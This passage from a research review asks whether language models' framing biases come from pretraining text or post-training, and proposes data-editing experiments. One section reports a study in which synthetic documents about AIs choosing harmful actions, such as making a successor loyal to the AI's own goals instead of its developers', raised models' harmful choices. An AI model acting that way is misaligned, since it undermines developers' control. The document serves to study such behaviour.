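| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 49.8% |
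| OLMo-2 7B | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 23.6% |

The contrast is still large in four families, but Qwen shows the reverse. One possible reason is that Alibaba used earlier chat models to filter Qwen's pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned from chat models' text before its own post-training. The researchers also tested OLMo-2's intermediate checkpoints. The largest change came with instruction tuning, which raised flips from 5.3% to 57.7% of the pairs the model had first answered correctly.

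The July study gave base and chat models identical prompts. In October, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) showed that identical prompts can make the comparison misleading. Chat models read prompts in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Four of the six base models in the October study rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

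Both base and tuned models can read plain text, and most of the base models did follow cues in that format. On matched plain-text questions, tuning significantly reduced flips in four of the six families. It raised them in OLMo-2, from 33% to 43%, but this rise was not significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. Much of the apparent effect of post-training in the earlier comparison could therefore come from the format.

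### What a few ordinary examples can do

Gupta and colleagues then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the tuned model followed cues at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, without any training, raised the base model's rate of following cues from 22% to 69% on questions where a chat model follows the cue. When the researchers rewrote the same eight turns as questions and answers without chat roles, the cues had no more influence than with no added text.

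Instruction tuning can make a model follow cues in chat format even when none of the examples show an assistant following one. A developer who searched the instruction data for such examples and deleted any they found might therefore see no improvement. The same could be true of framing. If the link between wording and advice comes from pretraining, and ordinary instruction examples only teach the model to act as an adviser, removing one-sided advice from the instruction data would not remove the link.

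The models' internal workings support this interpretation for cues. In three of five chat models, Gupta and colleagues reversed most flips by resetting eight attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Replacing some of these heads' weights with those of the base model barely changed how often a chat model flipped, so tuning had not built the behaviour into those weights. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B. The ten heads that respond most to a user's stated opinion already had an effect in the base model, and that effect more than doubled after instruction tuning.

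### Whether the findings conflict

Cross-tuning and base-to-chat comparisons answer different questions, so their results can both be right. Suppose that a model's framing gap is the product of two numbers:

observed gap = L × A

L is how strongly the model learned to associate wording with advice in pretraining. A is how far the model acts as an adviser, which is 0 for a base model and 1 after tuning on either of two instruction datasets. For example, L might be 50 points in one pretrained model and 10 in another.

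One researcher compares the first base model with its chat version, sees the gap rise from 0 to 50 points, and attributes all of it to post-training. Another swaps the instruction data, finds a 40-point difference between the pretrained models and none between the datasets, and attributes the difference to pretraining. In this example, the gap requires both the learned association and the tuning, so it can't meaningfully be divided into a share for each stage.

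The belief bias scores and the cue experiments both fit this explanation. The base models scored near zero on belief bias, but the direction of the bias after tuning could be predicted from the pretrained model. The geopolitical results are harder to interpret, because post-training may have given each model its developer's point of view, or it may have brought out associations from pretraining corpora that already differed between developers.

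Cross-tuning could separate these possibilities. A researcher could tune all seven base models on one open instruction dataset, such as Tulu-2, and repeat the test. If Qwen again scored strongly in favour of China, Alibaba's own post-training data would not be necessary for the bias. If all the models scored similarly, the differences between the published chat models would seem to come from post-training.

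The training stage responsible may also differ between behaviours. Developers have reasons to control what a model says about their own government, and fewer reasons to train it to react to "10% die". *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through instruction tuning, then rose sharply at the preference-learning stage. A related reasoning model went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring the preference. The two models used different preference data, with one set comparing chat answers and the other comparing the quality of reasoning. Attributing a behaviour to "post-training" is therefore too broad, because the effect of a stage depends on what its data rewards.

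### Wording and the later stages

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* addresses wording more directly. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B with 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They made each request 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A dominant answer, given in more than 65% of the direct attempts, counted as a deep bias if it persisted across the scenarios and as a shallow one if it did not.

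| Checkpoint | Deep bias | Shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Final model, after preference and reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training barely changed the share of deep biases but increased the share of shallow ones almost fivefold. Deep biases were also more similar to the base model's answers. The tuned model's most robust biased answers matched the base model's top answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for its least robust ones.

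This result could mean that post-training makes models more sensitive to wording, but it could also arise because post-training makes their answers less varied. If a base model spreads its answers widely, it has no dominant answer for a change in wording to displace, however sensitive it is. The scenarios also aren't equivalent frames, because someone could sensibly pick one number for a raffle ticket and another for a classroom exercise.

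The final stage, reinforcement learning, may matter as well. Gupta and colleagues found that cues had more influence after this stage than just before it in 12 of 13 comparisons. The stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, so annotators' preference for warnings is unlikely to affect it. None of these checkpoint studies measured the gap between a model's responses to two equivalent frames.

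### A framing test for every checkpoint

Such a test would take fairly little compute with OLMo's published checkpoints, since it involves no pretraining. The main difficulty is asking a base model for advice. A tester could write the start of a plain document, such as an advice column about an operation that "90% of patients survive" or that "10% of patients do not survive", and stop just before the recommendation. The tester would then measure how much the wording changes the probability that the text continues with advice to have the operation.

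The tester should give every checkpoint the same plain documents, and also ask the question in chat format at each checkpoint after the base model. Comparing plain-text results across checkpoints would show the effect of training, while comparing the two formats within one checkpoint would show the effect of format. The tests should also include decisions with an obviously better option, to confirm that the base model uses the information in the document.

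A gap that the base model already shows in plain text cannot come from annotators' preferences. If the gap first appears after preference learning, and appears in both formats, that stage is the likely source, although it might have brought out an association that the base model already had but the plain documents did not elicit.

OLMo's pretraining text is also public, so a researcher can measure the association between frames and conclusions in the text the model learned from instead of a proxy corpus. If that association matched the base model's gaps decision by decision, it would be better evidence for the data explanation than the clustering of 32 biases, though still a correlation within one corpus.

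### What transfers to closed models

Outsiders can rarely run these comparisons on closed models, because developers seldom release the base versions. The 2024 study could include the original GPT-3 because OpenAI had given outside researchers access to it. OpenAI never released the base version of GPT-4, so Itzhak and colleagues could use GPT-4 only as a point of reference. Without the base version, a tester who measures a chat model's framing gap cannot tell whether post-training created, revealed or reduced it.

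The results from open models suggest that a closed chat model's framing gap could depend on its pretrained model even if its base version would have looked neutral in a multiple-choice test. A gap that appeared only after instruction tuning would not show that the instruction data contained biased advice. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over to closed models, because most of the models in these studies have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and closed models may go through longer post-training with much more reinforcement learning.

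A tester who can't examine a closed model's training stages can study a related open model instead. For example, Google publishes base and chat versions of its Gemma models, so a tester could measure framing effects in both and compare the results with those from the closed Gemini models. If Gemma's base and chat versions and Gemini all showed the largest effects on the same decisions, a shared source in pretraining would become more plausible. But Gemma and Gemini may differ in both their data and their post-training, and similar effects could also come from what any reader would infer from the wording.

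Developers of closed models could determine much more directly at which training stage a framing gap appears. If they kept the base version and later checkpoints, they could run the same framing test on each and publish the gaps without revealing any training text. Outsiders would then know when the gap appeared, but they would still need evidence about the training text to explain why.

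## Experiments that change the training data

The most direct way to test whether training data causes a behaviour is to change the training text, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can keep architecture, size and post-training the same across the models they compare, so these factors can't confound the result.

Researchers can change the data at several points in training, and later changes usually take less compute. Pretraining a new model from scratch for each version of the text takes the most. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and each run took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Researchers can use less compute by restarting from a saved checkpoint and rewriting only the text that comes next. Another option is continued pretraining, which trains a finished base model on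 additional documents, as when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media. Tice and colleagues also tried this with 1 billion tokens, which would take roughly 36 processor-hours at the same compute per token as their full runs of about 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning often takes even less compute, because a few thousand examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

| Method | Training needed for each version | What a change in behaviour would establish | Main weakness |
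|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | A full run | The text affects the finished model under this training recipe | Most researchers can afford only small models and few runs |
| Rewriting one stretch of pretraining | A short run from a checkpoint | The edited documents matter at that point in training | Earlier text stays the same, and later training may undo the effect |
| Continued pretraining | A short run on a finished base model | The added text can change the behaviour | Text at the end of training can have more influence than the same text earlier |
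| Fine-tuning | A short run on selected examples | Concentrated examples can change the behaviour | The same examples might act differently within a large corpus |

### Rewriting one stretch of pretraining

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, give a general recipe for editing part of a model's pretraining text. They used the fully open OLMo 2, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For facts, the recipe works as follows:

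1. Select test items. These are facts, such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", that the model first gets right at a particular checkpoint and still gets right later.
2. Match documents to the items. The researchers search the text just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both Greece and Athens.
3. Modify the documents. Here, the researchers replace them with unrelated documents, nearly always of exactly the same length.
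4. Retrain from the previous checkpoint. Everything else stays the same, and the researchers compare the result with a model retrained on the unedited text.

Removing the matched documents lowered the models' accuracy on the selected facts and hardly changed it on other facts, so the documents evidently helped. If the models had relied on these documents alone, accuracy should have fallen to that of a simple rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, but it stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above that. The models may also have learned the facts from earlier text, which the researchers had not edited, or by connecting several documents.

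Removing every document that mentioned either Greece or Athens did eliminate the learning, but it required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% in the narrower edit. Replacing that many documents changes much else about the text, so the result is weaker evidence about any particular feature.

A second experiment, on gender bias, is closer to what a framing study would need, because it changed which words appear together without removing documents. In each test sentence, the model has to identify which of two professionals a pronoun refers to: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Nadkarni and colleagues selected sentence pairs that the model got right only when the pronoun matched the stereotype. They then found training documents that mentioned the relevant professions and swapped the stereotyped pronouns for the opposite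 gender. The swaps changed less than 1% of the tokens, but gender bias fell in both models, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions.

The same work shows why an edited model should be compared with repeated unedited runs. Nadkarni and colleagues had chosen items that the original run answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When they repeated the training on the same text from the same starting point, average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks was only 78.0% to 89.8%. They attribute the variation to the way training is divided among processors. If they had compared an edited run with the original alone, this drop would have looked like an effect of the edits, so they repeated every condition, including the unedited one, three or five times.

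Their edits covered only short stretches near the start of pretraining, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain in a finished model. Finding the right documents is also hard. GPT-5 checked samples of the matched documents and found that between 9.8% and 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the benchmark and search method. An edit that leaves a behaviour unchanged may therefore have missed the documents that influence it.

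### More or less text about misbehaving AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a whole kind of writing affects behaviour. People write a great deal about AI systems that deceive their makers or seize power, and a model trained on this might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant. The researchers compared four models with the same architecture:

- an unfiltered model, trained on ordinary web text
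- a filtered model, trained without most of the documents about AI
- a model with added synthetic documents in which AIs choose harmful actions
- a model with added synthetic documents in which AIs choose safe actions

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Each test question described a situation and offered a safe and a harmful action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503 questions to test whether the effect extended to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

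| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Safe examples added | 9% | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two models trained with added documents. Both received about the same amount of synthetic text on the same situations, so the large difference between them must come mainly from what the AIs in the documents did. The difference also appears on the held-back questions, so the models had not just memorised answers.

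The evidence that ordinary writing about AI causes harm is weaker. Adding harmful examples raised the rate by 6 points on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. Filtering lowered the rate, but the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and Tice and colleagues think the filtered model may know little about such situations. They also trained each model only once, so their error bars cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore be chance, though a fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large for that.

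All four models then went through identical post-training, which changed their ranking. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the model with safe examples 9%. The model with harmful examples did better than the unfiltered one, despite doing worse on the matched questions before post-training. A researcher who tested only the final models might have concluded that stories about harmful AI make models safer. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

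In the base models, documents added near the end of training had a larger effect than about ten times as many spread throughout. This advantage disappeared after post-training. The model given safe examples throughout training chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them in continued pretraining. Continued pretraining is therefore a reasonable way to choose which edits to test, but it may exaggerate the effect the same text would have in the middle of a corpus.

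### Several experiments in one training run

Researchers can reduce the cost by running several experiments in one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten experiments while training a single model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. One experiment added facts about invented people and places, and another added answers to benchmark questions.

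Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings. In the benchmark experiment, including questions four times in the training text raised the model's score on them by about 1 point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19 points. The experiments had little effect on the model's general ability. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments had used, compared with 55.51% for the same model trained without the experiments.

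The design works only if each experiment would have the same outcome on its own, so the main risk is interference, where one experiment changes the result of another. To check for this in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment and measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each experiment. They found no significant effect of any experiment on another's outcome, although the check was unsuitable for one experiment on memorisation. The method can detect interference, as it did when training on the answers to one science benchmark, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on a related one, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points.

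Framing experiments that share a training run would probably interfere with each other because they target similar behaviour, a situation in which Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution. Suppose a researcher balances the association between frames and conclusions in text about surgery but leaves text about home loans unchanged. If the model learns a general lesson from the surgery text, its framing gap might shrink by 10 points for surgery and 6 points for loans. Comparing the two topics within the run would then give an effect of 4 points rather than 10. König and colleagues note that everything in a training run shares the same parameters, so training on one document can change how the model handles another. A shared run could still show how much of the effect is specific to a topic, but measuring the whole effect requires separate runs with and without the edits.

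Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same changed data. Most effects were detectable in the smallest model and grew with size. The exception was mathematical reasoning, which improved only in models with at least 546 million parameters. If a small model showed no framing gap, we could not learn much about the gap in a large one by changing the small model's training data.

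### Fine-tuning on claims in different styles

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) fine-tuned models to try to change how they respond to framing. They started with 191,817 factual claims, some true and some false, and had a model restate each one in five styles. The authoritative version of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" begins with "According to a widely recognized authority on historical figures". The consensus style adds "It is widely acknowledged that", and the other three styles are emotional, sensationalist and prestigious.

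These frames are not equivalent, because someone could accept that Vaughan was born in Dallas and still doubt that an authority has said so. The added words may also be relevant evidence, since experts are more likely to endorse true claims than false ones. The outcome also differs, because the models judged whether claims were true and gave no advice.

De Lima and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to label claims as supported or refuted. They left the text and the correct labels unchanged but reduced the penalty for accepting false claims written in one chosen style. In the main experiment, they reduced it to 30% of its normal size. They did this separately for each style, using 15,000 examples.

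In Llama, the largest effect came from the authoritative style. The average probability that the model gave to accepting false claims in this style was 0.622, up from 0.569 in a model trained with full correction. The results give little sign that the changes were localised, although De Lima and colleagues describe them that way. The same training raised the probability for false claims in their original wording by slightly more, from 0.529 to 0.585. For every style they targeted, the change was within 0.005 of the average change over all the claims. The training seems to have raised or lowered the models' willingness to accept false claims regardless of wording.

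A control condition supports this reading. In it, the researchers reduced the penalty for the same number of false claims, chosen at random from all the styles. The average probability of accepting a false claim rose by 0.109, about twice as much as with the authoritative style. Without such a control, researchers could mistake a general effect of altered training for an effect of the frames.

Mistral moved in the opposite direction. It gave less probability to accepting false claims when it received less correction for false claims in the authoritative style. The same change to training can therefore have opposite effects in two models of similar size. The study shows that fine-tuning can shift how readily a model accepts claims, but it doesn't test whether pretraining text makes models respond differently to equivalent frames.

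### Why fine-tuning can mislead about pretraining

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model in ways that broader training does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking cakes. They compared each model's internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web pages before and after fine-tuning. The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added that difference to a model's activity as it answered ordinary questions, the answers resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, a model asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist could respond with advice about high-growth stocks.

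A language model acting as an investigator identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it had this information and could ask each model five questions. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even when it could ask 50 questions. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left few or no such traces.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring words about cakes, even when the prompt is about something else. Mixing in ordinary web text sharply reduced the traces, and even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject helped. In one small Llama model, however, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that fine-tuning was meant to teach.

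The same thing could happen in a framing study. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of medical passages in which the advice stays the same across frames, and the model's framing gap shrinks. The model may have learned that the wording is irrelevant, but the gap could also have shrunk because the model became cautious about everything or began to treat every question as a medical one. In pretraining, the same passages would be mixed with billions of others, and responding to everything in one of these ways would not help the model predict them.

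Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in how often the model sees the same data. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where scientists often fine-tune a model on the same private documents several times to measure how much it leaks. In pretraining, a model typically sees a document once and may forget it if it came early, so fine-tuning experiments tend to overstate the leakage. This is a failure of construct validity, so a larger fine-tuning sample would make the measurement more precise, but it would still measure the wrong effect.

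Fine-tuning is still useful for answering questions about post-training, which it resembles. It is also a low-compute way to test whether a framing gap can be changed at all. But removing the gap would not show where it came from.

### A framing experiment with four arms

No experiment described here has changed how often conclusions follow equivalent frames in a pretraining corpus, but the methods exist, and an open model such as OLMo would be suitable. The main experiment should involve pretraining a model from scratch, because framing associations are probably spread through the whole corpus, and editing one part would leave most of them in place.

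The researcher first finds passages that state a probability and reach a conclusion. The earlier worked example has 500 passages with each wording and an association of 40 percentage points. The researcher then creates four versions of the corpus, called arms, that differ only in these passages.

| Arm | Passages edited | Recommended after "90% survive" | Recommended after "10% die" | Association |
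|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Irrelevant edits | 400 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Balanced | 400 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Reversed | 400 | 30% | 70% | −40 points |

In the last three arms, the researcher edits the same 400 passages. Before the edits, half use the wording "90% survive" and recommend the treatment, while the other half use "10% die" and don't recommend it. In the reversed arm, the researcher swaps the wording in all 400, so "90% survive" becomes "10% die" and vice versa. In the balanced arm, the researcher swaps it in 200, half from each group, and makes an irrelevant edit to the rest, such as changing "90% survive" to "nine in ten survive". In the irrelevant-edits arm, the researcher makes only irrelevant edits, to all 400. None of these edits changes the number of recommendations or the number of passages that use each frame.

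If this association causes the model's framing gap, the gap should be smaller in the balanced arm than in the irrelevant-edits arm, and smaller still or negative in the reversed arm. If the gap changes equally in all three edited arms, the editing itself caused the change. If it doesn't change in any of them, this association is probably not the main cause, assuming the search found most of the relevant passages. The design can't separate imitation of human bias from information in the writer's choice of words, since both work through the same counts.

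Intermediate doses make the test stricter. If the researcher swaps the wording in a share s of the 400 passages, the association in percentage points is

40 − 80s

Swapping a quarter of the passages leaves an association of 20 points, and swapping three quarters gives −20. A gap that falls steadily over all five values of s (0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1) would be hard to explain by a quirk in one version of the text. The search will miss some passages, so the researcher should measure the association again in a fresh sample after editing. If the search finds only half of them, the "balanced" corpus still has an association of about 20 points.

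People need to check the edits. For example, "only 10% die" cannot become "only 90% survive", because "only" would then suggest that 90% is low. Other parts of a passage, such as a heading about mortality, may also reveal the original frame. The edits should come after the developer's usual cleaning steps, because Frauen and colleagues note that removing duplicates may alter how often facts appear in a corpus. If the cleaning came later, it might remove more passages from one arm of the experiment than from another.

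The researcher then gives every model the same post-training and tests it before and after. Tice and colleagues found that the ranking of the arms can change between the two tests. Repeating the post-training with a second instruction dataset, as in cross-tuning, would show whether the effect depends on the choice of dataset.

The tests should include topics the researcher did not edit in the training data, such as home loans or job offers. If balancing the medical passages shrinks the gap only for medical questions, the model learned separate associations for each subject. If it also shrinks the gap for loans, the model learned something more general about how wording and advice go together. The word-association explanation predicts little change for either medical questions or loans.

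The test prompts should also suit the model's size. Small models seem to overlook "not", so "90% survive" and "10% die" are better wordings than "60% will" and "40% will not". Before paying for the full experiment, the researcher should check that a model of the chosen size, trained on the original text, has a framing gap.

### How many prompts and how many training runs

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose a model trained on the corpus with irrelevant edits changes its recommendation between frames in 32% of prompt pairs, roughly the rate that Zhang and colleagues found in deployed models. The researcher wants to detect a fall to 25% in the balanced arm, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent prompt pairs needed in each arm is

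n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.32 and p₂ = 0.25,

n = 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.1875) / 0.0049 ≈ 650

The 650 pairs must be independent. Zhang and colleagues used 240 decisions at four probability levels, or 960 pairs, but a model that changes its advice about an operation at one probability is more likely to do so at another. If results for the same decision correlate at 0.5, each set of four counts as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent pairs. The 960 pairs then count as 384, and the researcher would need about 410 decisions instead of 240 to reach 650.

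These 650 pairs are enough to compare two particular models but not two training corpora, because another model trained on the same corpus would have a somewhat different rate. In Nadkarni and colleagues' repeated runs on unedited text, the standard deviation of accuracy on the three multiple-choice benchmarks ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points. Framing scores also varied widely between random seeds in the cross-tuning experiment.

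Suppose the rate of changed recommendations has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. With one run per arm, the difference between the arms has a standard error of at least √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points, however many prompts the researcher uses, so a true fall of 7 points would be hard to tell from chance. With 650 pairs per run, the researcher needs seven or eight runs in each arm to have the same 80% chance of detecting the fall. Even with unlimited prompts, the researcher would need six or seven.

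Eight runs of each of the four arms and two intermediate doses make 48 runs. If the processor time for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a run the size of Bordt and Pawelczyk's would take about 1,700 processor-hours. All 48 would take about 80,000, roughly the same as Tice and colleagues' four models at 20,000 hours each. For a question about the effect of data, many runs of a small model can be a better use of the same computing power than a single run of each version of a larger one.

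A cheaper pilot could use continued pretraining to choose the topics and doses. The researcher should mix the edited passages with ordinary text and treat the size of the effect as provisional.

### What a positive result would establish about a closed model

If, across eight runs of each condition, the framing gap shrank in the balanced arm, reversed in the reversed arm and stayed the same after irrelevant edits, that would be strong evidence that the association can cause a framing gap in a model trained this way. It would also refute the view that only post-training can produce one, particularly if the base models already showed the pattern.

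It would not establish that the same association caused the gap in GPT-4.1. The closed corpus would have to contain a similar association, and the effect would have to survive in a much larger model after a different and probably longer post-training. König and colleagues describe both successes and failures in predicting the performance of large models from small ones. In one case, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions work best for how well a model predicts text. Their record is mixed for other outcomes, and conclusions about which data is best can change when the researcher alters other training settings.

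Running the experiment at several model sizes would help. If the effect of balancing grows with model size, for example from 5 points at 500 million parameters to 8 at 1.5 billion and 11 at 3 billion, it is more likely to matter in a large model than if it shrinks. But the trend could still end at a size that nobody outside the developer can afford to test.

The gap in the closed model might also have more than one sufficient cause. The model's pretraining text may contain the association, and its annotators may have rewarded warnings after any mention of death. Either could produce the gap alone, so removing the association from the pretraining text would change little, even though the small experiment showed that the association can cause a gap. The data-origin claim about pretraining would then be false for that model.

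A negative result would have similar limits. If balancing the association made no difference in several open models that had clear framing gaps, the pretraining explanation would become less likely for closed models too. But the researcher would have ruled out only one association in certain passages, at the model sizes tested, and other text could still be responsible.
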